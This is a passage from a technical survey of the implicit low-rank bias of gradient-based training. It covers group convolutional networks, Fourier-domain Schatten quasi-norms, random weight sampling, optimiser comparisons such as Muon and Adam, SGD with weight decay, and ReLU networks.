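They use Yun and colleagues' condition that the last layer starts with the smallest coefficient at every frequency, and write that Gaussian initialisation satisfies it with high probability. This is wrong if all L layers are initialised from the same distribution, because the last layer then has the smallest coefficient at a given frequency with probability only 1/L. For three layers and the group of eight circular shifts, which has five independent frequencies, the condition holds with probability 1/243. Their statement also omits the assumption that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction, which Yun and colleagues' corrected theorem requires.

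The theorem for non-commutative groups replaces the coefficients' absolute values with singular values. The predictor converges in direction to a stationary point of

minimise (Σ_ρ d_ρ Σ_r σ_r^(2/L))^(L/2) subject to the same constraints.

It holds for almost all linearly separable data sets, almost all initialisations and any bounded sequence of step sizes, provided that

- the loss goes to zero;
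- the gradient with respect to β converges in direction;
- the weights converge in direction;
- the limiting predictor has a positive margin.

The main text states the theorem for three or more layers. The appendix version also covers two layers, with one more assumption for that case.

As with ordinary convolutions, a stationary point for three or more layers need not be a minimum. In the example, the third predictor is a stationary point, although its objective value is twice that of the second. A three-layer network can reach it. If training starts balanced, with coefficients that share the singular vectors of the input, the singular value that this predictor uses dominates when it starts larger than all the others and more than 2³ = 8 times as large as the one the second predictor uses.

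### From the weights to the predictor

The proof has three steps. The first uses Gunasekar and colleagues' result that the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimising their total squared norm under the same constraints. Let z = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i, with α_i ≥ 0, be the combination of support vectors in the optimality conditions of that problem. In Fourier space, the conditions read

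ŵ_l = ŵ_{l+1}† ··· ŵ_L† ẑ ŵ₁† ··· ŵ_{l−1}†.

The second step sets up the optimality conditions of the target problem over β. They require ẑ to be a generalised gradient of the Schatten quasi-norm at β̂. Lawrence and colleagues derive the set of these gradients at matrices without full rank, where the quasi-norm is not differentiable.

The third step shows that the first set of conditions implies the second. As for the smallest factors of a matrix, the conditions on the weights make neighbouring layers balanced, so β̂β̂† = (ŵ_Lŵ_L†)^L. The equation for the last layer also gives ŵ_Lŵ_L† = ẑβ̂†. Together these yield

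ẑβ̂† = (β̂β̂†)^(1/L).

So for each positive singular value σ of β̂, ẑ has the same singular vectors and the singular value σ^(2/L − 1). This is the derivative of σ^(2/L) up to a constant factor, as the target problem requires.

The two-layer case needs an extra assumption because of the directions in which β̂ is zero. With three or more layers, σ^(2/L) has infinite slope at zero, so any value of ẑ is acceptable in those directions. With two layers the slope is 1, so no singular value of ẑ may exceed 1. Lawrence and colleagues assume this bound, and believe that a finer analysis could derive it from the other assumptions. The optimality conditions for the weights do not imply it by themselves. For instance, the third predictor in the example satisfies them with ẑ = diag(2, 1) in the two-dimensional block if all weights for the unused directions are zero.

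The last two steps use only the optimality conditions, so for gradient flow, the results of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky can replace most of the convergence assumptions. With three or more layers, the conclusion therefore holds if the total exponential loss ever falls below 1.

### Infinite groups

Some useful groups, such as the rotations of a sphere, are infinite. A computer cannot store an arbitrary function on such a group, so practical networks use band-limited filters, which keep only the Fourier coefficients at finitely many low-frequency representations. Lawrence and colleagues extend the theorem to band-limited networks on compact Lie groups, including the rotations of a sphere. They assume that the inputs and filters have real Fourier coefficients and that gradient descent acts on those coefficients directly. The convergence assumptions stay the same.

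The irreducible representations of the group of rotations of the sphere have dimensions 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. A filter that keeps the first four has 1 + 9 + 25 + 49 = 84 trainable parameters.

### The uncertainty principle

Low Fourier rank has a visible consequence for β itself. An uncertainty principle that Meshulam proved in 1992 covers every non-zero function f on a finite group:

(number of non-zero values of f) × Σ_ρ d_ρ rank f̂(ρ) ≥ |G|.

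*The uncertainty principle* (Wigderson and Wigderson, 2020) presents a short proof by Greg Kuperberg. Let M be the largest absolute value of f, S the sum of its absolute values, and s the largest singular value of any coefficient. The matrices ρ(u) preserve length, so s ≤ S. The inverse transform gives |G|·M ≤ Σ_ρ d_ρ Σ_r σ_r, and the right side is at most s times the weighted rank. S is at most M times the number of non-zero values of f. Combining these inequalities and dividing by M shows that |G| is at most the number of non-zero values times the weighted rank.

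On the triangle group, a spike that is 1 at e and 0 elsewhere has coefficients 1, 1 and the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so its weighted rank is 1 + 1 + 2 · 2 = 6. It has one non-zero value, so the product is 6. A constant function has six non-zero values, but only its trivial coefficient is non-zero, so its weighted rank is 1 and the product is again 6. As Wigderson and Wigderson note, the bound is exact for every function that is constant on a subgroup and zero elsewhere. The next table lists four such functions, scaled to length 1, with their Schatten-2/L values.

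| Where f is non-zero | Non-zero values | Weighted rank | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 6 | 6.00 | 14.70 |
| e, a | 2 | 3 | 4.24 | 7.35 |
| e, r, r² | 3 | 2 | 3.46 | 4.90 |
| all six elements | 6 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The implicit bias of these networks therefore penalises predictors with few non-zero entries, and does so more heavily with three layers than with two. In the earlier example, the predictor with the smallest Euclidean norm has two zeros, while the one with the smallest two-layer penalty has none. Low Fourier rank forces a function to have many non-zero values, but a function with many non-zero values can still have full Fourier rank.

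### Experiments

Lawrence and colleagues trained three-layer group convolutional, ordinary convolutional and fully connected linear networks. One task used random inputs on the eight symmetries of a square. Another was to tell handwritten 1s from 5s, using a 6,272-element group that combines the shifts of a 28 × 28 image with the symmetries of the square. They also tried a 200-element group with representations of dimension up to 8.

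All the networks fitted their training data. In both the square and the digit tasks, the group convolutional network ended with the smallest Schatten norm in Fourier space. On the square, this norm approached the minimum over all predictors that fit the data, as estimated from a convex relaxation. The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which could have a much larger norm.

The structure was easiest to see on the group of 60 symmetries of a regular 30-sided polygon, which has four irreducible representations of dimension 1 and 14 of dimension 2. After training, the large coefficients of the group convolutional network lay in a few 2 × 2 blocks, and the entries within a block were similar in size, which Lawrence and colleagues interpret as a sign of low rank. The fully connected network showed no such pattern. The ordinary convolutional network showed some of this pattern, possibly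 because the group of circular shifts has related representations.

They then added ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network has no single β, so they approximated it by a linear function at each training example and averaged the norms. A ReLU network on the 60-element group and a network for digits projected onto a sphere both again tended toward small Schatten norms. The spherical network also differed from the theory's setting by using several channels per layer and a cross-entropy loss.

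Nonlinear functions also weaken the argument from weights to predictor. A linear network can produce the same β from many sets of weights, and the quasi-norm measures the smallest weight norm among them. *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) calculates how much of this freedom remains when each layer applies a polynomial of degree two or more. The functions such a network can express form a set of dimension L(|G| − 1) + 1. For three layers on the triangle group, this dimension is 16. The network has 18 weights, and rescaling the layers against each other accounts for the difference. The linear network also has 18 weights, but its predictors form a set of only six dimensions.

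Lawrence and colleagues measured these norms on training data and did not test generalisation. They point out that the bias could help or hurt, depending on whether the true predictor has a small Schatten norm in Fourier space. They are somewhat optimistic because a few low-frequency coefficients often describe natural spherical images well.

### Networks with an invariant output

People usually choose group convolutions because the correct output should not change when a symmetry acts on the input. The networks in these theorems lack this invariance because their last layer is fully connected. If they were invariant, they could only compute a multiple of the input's average over the group, since they are linear. Chen and Zhu (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, therefore argue that the low-rank result does not explain why group convolutional networks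 generalise well.

They study networks whose inputs are ordinary vectors, on which the group acts by matrices, and whose output is exactly invariant. These include group convolutional networks with several channels that average over the group before the last layer. Once the exponential loss falls below 1, gradient flow converges in direction to the invariant predictor with the largest margin. If the group acts by rotations and reflections, this is the ordinary margin at any depth.

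The sparsity disappears because averaging keeps only the trivial representation. Each convolution then acts through the sum of its filter over the group, a matrix that mixes channels. The network behaves like a fully connected one with a single output, applied to the average of all the input's transformed copies.

Suppose the group swaps the two entries of a vector and the only training input is (1, 2), with label +1. The averaged input is (1.5, 1.5), so the invariant network learns the direction (1, 1). A fully connected network learns (1, 2), but if its training data also include the swapped copy (2, 1), it learns (1, 1) as well. On the two copies together, the direction (1, 1) has a margin of 2.12, compared with 1.79 for (1, 2). Chen and Zhu prove that, for groups that act by rotations and reflections, the invariant network learns the same direction as a fully connected network trained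 on the augmented data.

They also bound the test error for separable data whose distribution is invariant. The bound is proportional to the length of the longest averaged input, whereas the usual bound for a fully connected network uses the length of the longest input. The benefit depends on how much averaging shortens the inputs, and there is none if each input is already invariant.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that a nonlinear equivariant network with an invariant loss learns the same solution from the original data as from a fully augmented data set, because transforming a training example does not change the gradient. This holds for most optimisers, but it does not determine which solution the network learns.

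### Low Fourier rank without a built-in group

Low-rank coefficients can also arise when the task involves a group but the network is not equivariant. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a two-layer network of this kind to predict the product of two group elements. Each hidden unit has three weight vectors, one for each input and one for the output, and squares the sum of its two inputs.

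They prove that, from a random start, each unit converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation and its conjugate, and that its remaining coefficient matrices have rank one. Training increases the trace of a product of three coefficient matrices, one from each of the three vectors, whose lengths are held fixed. If each matrix spreads a fixed Frobenius norm equally over r aligned singular directions, this trace is proportional to 1/√r, so it is largest at rank one. The proof shows that equilibria of higher rank are saddle points, which training from a random start avoids.

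The theorem assumes that the training data include every pair of elements, that the weight vectors keep a fixed length, and that an approximate loss replaces the true one. The approximation follows true training only for a limited time, but the theorem is about the limit of infinite time. The result also describes single units, and different units end up with different representations, so the network as a whole need not have low Fourier rank.

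Such networks learn in an order similar to that in the fully observed matrix problem. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks trained from a vanishingly small initialisation learn to multiply a sequence of group elements one irreducible representation at a time, in an order determined by the Fourier coefficients of the vectors that encode the elements.

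All these theorems concern gradient descent or gradient flow, and other optimisers may behave differently. The basis of each representation is arbitrary, and Schatten norms do not depend on it. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) discusses a result by Zhang on equivariant networks whose weights are written in a basis adapted to the representations. Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises its updates, behaves the same way when this basis is rotated. AdamW's behaviour changes because it rescales each weight separately, so the solutions it tends to reach may depend on the basis in a way that no Schatten norm can describe.

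## Random weights, noisy training and ReLU networks: how far the results reach

Gradient descent on a product of factors often ends at a low-rank solution, while gradient descent on the matrix itself does not. This comparison doesn't show whether factorisation would also lead to low rank without gradient descent. If most factors that fit the data had a low-rank product, almost any search method would find a low-rank solution.

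### Drawing random weights until they fit

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, test this idea with a method called Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws all the factors at random until a draw's training loss is below a fixed threshold. The volume hypothesis is the claim that such draws usually predict well. In earlier experiments on neural networks, Chiang and colleagues found that random draws predicted about as well as gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein found that they did worse, especially in wide networks.

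Alexander and colleagues study matrix sensing with factors of inner dimension k, the width. They draw the entries of each factor independently from a symmetric distribution and divide them by the square root of the number of columns, which keeps the product at a similar size as k grows. They compute prediction error on measurements orthogonal to the training ones, which in matrix completion is the mean squared error on the missing entries.

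Their first theorem shows that, as the width k grows with depth and threshold fixed, a draw that fits the data becomes no more likely to predict well than a draw made without regard to the data. With Gaussian weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order 1/√k.

The reason is easiest to see with two layers, where each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of k random terms. By the central limit theorem, the entries approach independent normal variables as k grows, so in the limit the known entries carry no information about the missing ones. In the table of film ratings, if a very wide random product happens to match 4, 3 and 5, its missing entry x is still spread around 0, whereas under gradient descent from a small start x tends toward 20/3.

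Their second theorem is about depth and has the opposite conclusion. It assumes that the target has rank one and Frobenius norm 1, that the measurements satisfy RIP of rank 2, and that the random Gaussian factors are rescaled so that their product also has norm 1. With L layers, a draw that fits the data then predicts well except with probability of order 1/L. A long product of random matrices is usually close to rank one, and RIP ensures that a nearly rank-one matrix that fits the measurements is close to the target.

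Random matrix theory shows that a product of random matrices approaches rank one as layers are added, but more slowly when the matrices are wider. In a long product of independent 5 × 5 Gaussian matrices, each extra layer reduces the ratio of the second singular value to the first by about 13 per cent on average. For 100 × 100 matrices the reduction is only about 0.5 per cent, so a wider product needs proportionally more layers to come equally close to rank one. The product tends toward rank one whatever the data, so the theorem does not suggest that random draws would find a rank-two target.

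In experiments with a 5 × 5 target of rank one and 15 measurements, random draws of the weights predicted worse as width increased, until they were no better than draws that ignored the data. Their accuracy approached that of gradient descent as depth increased, up to ten layers. Gradient descent predicted well throughout, in both linear and tanh networks.

For wide two-layer products, the low-rank bias therefore needs both the factorised form and gradient descent. Two details weaken the formal comparison. The width theorem assumes that the variance of the weights is fixed, whereas the recovery theorem for gradient descent that Alexander and colleagues cite requires it to shrink at least as fast as k^(−27/2). The width theorem also assumes a fixed loss threshold, so a much stricter threshold at each width might still give good predictions.

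In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2021), Huh, Mobahi and colleagues had already conjectured that deeper networks have low-rank solutions because a larger share of their weight settings produces such solutions. They trained linear networks on regression problems with several optimisers, including Adam and an evolutionary search, and also took the best of 100,000 random draws of the weights. With every method, the outputs of the last hidden layer had lower effective rank in deeper networks. The random draws did not reach zero training loss, so they are weaker evidence than the other runs.

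The starting weights do not fully explain this trend. When Huh and colleagues gave shallower networks the same distribution of initial products as a 32-layer network, the shallower ones still ended at higher ranks.

### Muon, Adam and other optimisers

Changing the optimiser can remove the order in which gradient descent learns singular values. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) compares six optimisers on a fully observed target, without weight decay. Its theorems assume that the factors are balanced and share the target's singular vectors.

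Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. Muon similarly replaces every non-zero singular value of a gradient matrix with 1. In the aligned setting, both make the singular values of each factor grow at the same constant speed. K-FAC instead corrects the gradient with an estimate of the loss's curvature.

The next table shows results from their equations for the earlier two-layer example, with target diag(4, 2, 1) and a starting product of 10⁻⁶ times the identity. The last column describes an extra direction in which the target is zero. Time units differ between optimisers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

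| Optimiser | Half-height times for 4, 2 and 1 | Direction with target zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.90, 3.63, 6.91 | takes 500,000 to halve |
| Muon or sign descent | 1.41, 1.00, 0.71 | reaches zero at 0.001 |
| K-FAC | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | takes 0.35 to halve |

Muon finishes learning the smallest eigenvalue first. At t = 1, all three eigenvalues of W are about 1, so W has full effective rank. At a comparable stage, gradient descent has learned only the largest eigenvalue. But Muon also removes the unwanted direction almost at once, while gradient descent hardly shrinks it. Sabanayagam and Lucey therefore reject a single ranking of optimisers by the strength of their low-rank bias.

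A fully observed target has only one solution, so these theorems describe timing, not the choice between solutions. The earlier problem with one measurement, 2w₁₁ + w₂₂ = 2, shows that the optimiser can also change which solution is reached. From a small multiple of the identity, gradient flow on two factors ends near diag(1, 0). Muon and sign descent increase both diagonal entries equally, so in the limit of small steps they end at diag(2/3, 2/3), however small the initialisation. This matrix has rank two and trace 4/3, compared with a minimum trace of 1, but its largest singular value is the smallest possible among solutions.

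Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant ε. Sabanayagam and Lucey find that a simplified version without memory acts like sign descent when the gradient is much larger than ε and like gradient descent when it is much smaller. With two layers, a target eigenvalue of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸, the change occurs when the eigenvalue of W is about 10⁻¹⁶. Ordinary initialisations are far above this, so the simplified Adam behaves like sign descent almost from the beginning. The calculation requires factors that are diagonal in the coordinates of the weights and does not cover full Adam. In the completion experiments of Shin and Yun, deeper factorisations still reached lower ranks under Adam.

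In K-FAC, people add a positive constant to the curvature estimate for numerical stability. This damping also brings back the slow growth of small singular values. Shampoo, which rescales gradients using their accumulated history, behaves like gradient descent at first, but the smaller singular values later catch up.

In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) studied Muon from a small random initialisation, also with a fully observed target and two factors. The factors first align with each other and the target, then all the singular values grow at the same rate. With a constant step size, Muon keeps oscillating around the solution, so the steps must shrink for it to converge. Rhee and colleagues support this account with calculations and experiments but do not prove it rigorously.

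### Finite steps and random batches

Gradient descent with finite steps leaves the path of gradient flow, and this can change the solution it reaches even for commuting measurements. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, calculate the change for networks with diagonal layers that are trained without a penalty to fit a system of linear equations. If all L layers start equal and positive, the network computes a vector β with entries β_k = u_k^L, where u_k is the kth diagonal entry of each layer. They prove that gradient descent converges if its step sizes meet an explicit upper bound and do not shrink to zero. It converges to the solution that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different start.

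For two layers, this effective start is

β_k(0)·e^(δ_k),

where δ_k sums the errors of all the steps. The bound on the length of the vector δ is proportional to the largest step size. Earlier work on such networks with more than two layers had needed exponentially small steps. The errors always have the same sign, so the effective start of every entry is smaller than the real one, at any depth.

A smaller effective start does not always mean a sparser solution, because each entry's effective start can shrink by a different amount. The vector version of the problem above, 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, is an example, with two layers, both entries starting at 10⁻⁴ and a step size of 0.01. The first entry has the larger gradient, so its effective start falls by about 28 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the second. This removes some of the first entry's advantage, and the second ends at about 0.0108 instead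 of 0.0100. Halving the step size roughly halves this difference.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend the analysis to networks that can represent negative entries and to stochastic gradient descent with random batches. In all cases, the limit is related to a weighted sum of absolute values whose weights depend on the effective initialisation. For diagonal networks, small finite steps and random batches therefore adjust the bias of gradient flow without replacing it.

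### One-way jumps with an L2 penalty

Random sampling can have a much larger effect when the loss includes weight decay, an L2 penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. Wang and Jacot study this case for matrix completion with at least three layers, where each step of stochastic gradient descent uses one observed entry. Gradient descent can get stuck at a local minimum whose rank is higher than necessary. They prove that stochastic gradient descent can jump from such a point to a lower rank but cannot jump back.

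The growth equation for balanced factors explains why it cannot jump back. With the penalty, a singular value σ of the product follows

σ̇ = Lσ^(2 − 2/L)·a − 2Lλσ,

where a is the push from the data. With three layers, the penalty is stronger whenever σ is below (2λ/a)³. For λ = 0.1 and a = 1, any singular value below 0.008 shrinks. The push stays bounded as long as the weights do, so no sequence of sampled entries can rescue a singular value that is small enough. With two layers both terms are proportional to σ, and there is no such threshold.

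A jump to rank r can happen when all the entries sampled over a long period lie in the same r rows or columns. Only the penalty then acts on the weights for the other rows or columns, so they decay to nearly zero. For a d × d matrix, the theorem shows that such a run of samples has probability at least (r/d)^T, where T is of order 1/(λη), up to logarithmic factors, and η is the step size.

These guarantees are very weak in practice. Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network on

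[1, ?; 0.25, 1],

whose rank-one completion has a 4 in the gap. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, T is about 50, so the bound on the probability is roughly 10⁻¹⁵. The example rates they give for their theorem would also require a step size of about 10⁻¹⁷. The network nevertheless jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. When they reduced λ and η after the jump, training recovered the missing entry, but when they reduced them before it, training ended at rank two.

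Deeper networks jumped more readily. With 0.1 instead of 0.25, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

This bias is partly explicit, because the penalty already favours products with a small Schatten-2/L value and shrinks the weights that the sampled entries do not use. The penalty also maintains the noise from random sampling. Without it, a matrix that fits every observed entry has zero gradient on each of them, so sampling no longer moves the weights. Stochastic gradient descent adds a way to escape the higher-rank minima.

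The theorem applies to every r ≥ 1, so training with fixed settings eventually falls to rank one or lower, even if fitting the data requires a higher rank. The user therefore has to end the noisy phase before the rank drops too low. The proof of the jumps also assumes that entries are sampled independently. In practice, training usually goes through a shuffled data set once per pass, which can prevent the long runs that the proof requires.

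### A ReLU network that passes over a rank-one solution

The results so far mainly concern networks without nonlinear functions. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, prove that the low-rank bias can disappear when a ReLU separates the layers. They study the network V·ReLU(Wx), where V and W are 2 × 2 matrices, trained by gradient flow on the squared loss without a penalty. The data are two inputs of length 1, more than 90 but less than 180 degrees apart, with linearly independent outputs of length 1.

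V must have rank two to produce the two outputs, but W can have rank one. Its two rows can point in opposite directions, so that each hidden unit responds to only one input. Timor and colleagues prove that if gradient flow starts from small weights and the loss reaches zero, W has rank two rather than one.

The proof uses the fact that if a solution had a rank-one W, each of the two hidden units would respond to a different input, and their rows of W would point in exactly opposite directions. Once a unit responds to only one input, the gradient changes its row only along that input. The final rows therefore stay too close to the directions of the two inputs to be exactly opposite.

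A second theorem assumes that V starts at zero and that the rows of W start small, in random directions. It gives a lower bound on the probability that W ends up not even close to rank one. For inputs 120 degrees apart, the final rows of W are between 60 and 150 degrees apart with probability at least 2/9.

If the initial weights are tiny and each unit responds to a different input from the beginning, the rows of W end almost exactly at the two inputs. For inputs 120 degrees apart, W has a stable rank of 1.33, and the squared weights of both layers add up to 4. The smallest total for a solution with a rank-one W is about 4.62. In this example, training reaches smaller weights rather than a lower rank.

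A linear network could not fit the same data with rank one, because VW has to produce two independent outputs. The theorem therefore shows that gradient flow does not reach a low-rank solution that the ReLU makes possible, not that adding a ReLU raises the rank for given data.

Timor and colleagues also trained this network 288 times on inputs about 90.6 degrees apart, starting from weight vectors of length 10⁻⁴. Only 79 runs reached a loss below 10⁻⁴, and both matrices had stable ranks well above one in all of them.

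### Deep ReLU networks with the smallest weights

For deep ReLU networks, Timor and colleagues prove a positive result, but it concerns solutions with the smallest possible weights. Suppose that a network with k layers fits data with nonnegative outputs, and that no layer has a Frobenius norm above B. Suppose also that at least one input of length at most 1 has an output of at least 1. Now take a deeper network with K layers, at least as wide, and choose the weights with the smallest total squared norm that fit the same data. In each layer, divide the largest singular value by the Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 only for a rank-one matrix, and its average over the layers is at least

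B^(−k/K).

For k = 2 and B = 3, the bound is 0.58 with four layers, 0.90 with 20 and 0.99 with 200.

The proof compares the optimum with a network built by adding layers of a single unit each to the shallow one. These layers pass the nonnegative output forward, and rescaling spreads the total gain across all K layers. Every layer of the optimum therefore has a Frobenius norm of at most B^(k/K), which approaches 1 as K grows. The network must turn an input of length at most 1 into an output of at least 1, so the layers' largest singular values must average at least 1. In a very deep network, the other singular values must then be small on average. A few layers can still have high rank, because the bound applies only to the average.

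For classification with the exponential or logistic loss, the corresponding bound approaches 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 instead of 1. A ReLU layer needs two units to pass on both positive and negative values, and a matrix with two equal singular values has a ratio of exactly 1/√2. The theorem therefore guarantees a result closer to rank two than to rank one.

Neither theorem proves that gradient descent reaches these solutions. With squared loss, no known result shows that gradient flow on ReLU networks finds the smallest weights, so the theorem mainly describes training with a small explicit L2 penalty. In classification, which needs no penalty, the low-rank result requires the global optimum of the margin problem, but gradient flow has only been proven to reach a stationary point.

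### Measurements in trained networks

Huh and colleagues measured the effective rank of features in nonlinear networks, testing six activation functions, including ReLU and tanh. When training loss was near zero, the effective rank again fell as they added layers. Adding nonlinear layers also changes which functions a network can compute, so this measurement does not isolate the effect of depth.

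To isolate it, they replaced each layer of an image classifier with a product of several matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. This doesn't change which functions the network can represent. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using four matrices per layer raised test accuracy from 57.0 to 63.5 per cent, and most singular values of the feature similarity matrix were close to zero. Using eight matrices per layer raised accuracy only to 61.5 per cent.

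The baseline in this comparison had no explicit penalty. Adding a nuclear norm penalty gave 58.1 per cent, and adding a penalty on effective rank gave 57.2. On the larger ImageNet dataset, using two matrices per layer added 1.8 percentage points for the eight-layer AlexNet and 0.4 for ResNet-18, but reduced accuracy for ResNet-34 and deeper ResNets.

In both the original and the modified classifier, the effective rank of the weights first fell and later rose, so it did not follow the theory's simple pattern throughout training. Huh and colleagues suggest that the theory's assumptions of balanced initial weights and tiny steps may not hold in practice. Alexander and colleagues found that networks trained by gradient descent made worse predictions with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, than with linear or tanh activations.

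In *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues report theory and experiments in which stochastic gradient descent with weight decay pushes weight matrices toward low rank. The effect is stronger with smaller batches and larger steps.

This pattern has a simple explanation. In a fully connected layer, each training example contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, so a batch of b examples changes the layer by a matrix of rank at most b. Weight decay gradually erases old changes, so the layer is approximately a sum of recent ones, which limits its rank. This limit is often too loose to matter. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a change takes about 46,000 steps to fade to 1 per cent of its size, so even with batches of one example, the limit on rank would be about 46,000.

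In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori show that stationary points of a loss with an L2 penalty have low-rank weight matrices and equal norms across layers. Researchers had previously derived these properties from the path of gradient descent or gradient flow. Because the penalty alone can produce low-rank weights, finding them in a network trained with weight decay is not evidence of an implicit bias unless they also appear in a matching run without the penalty.
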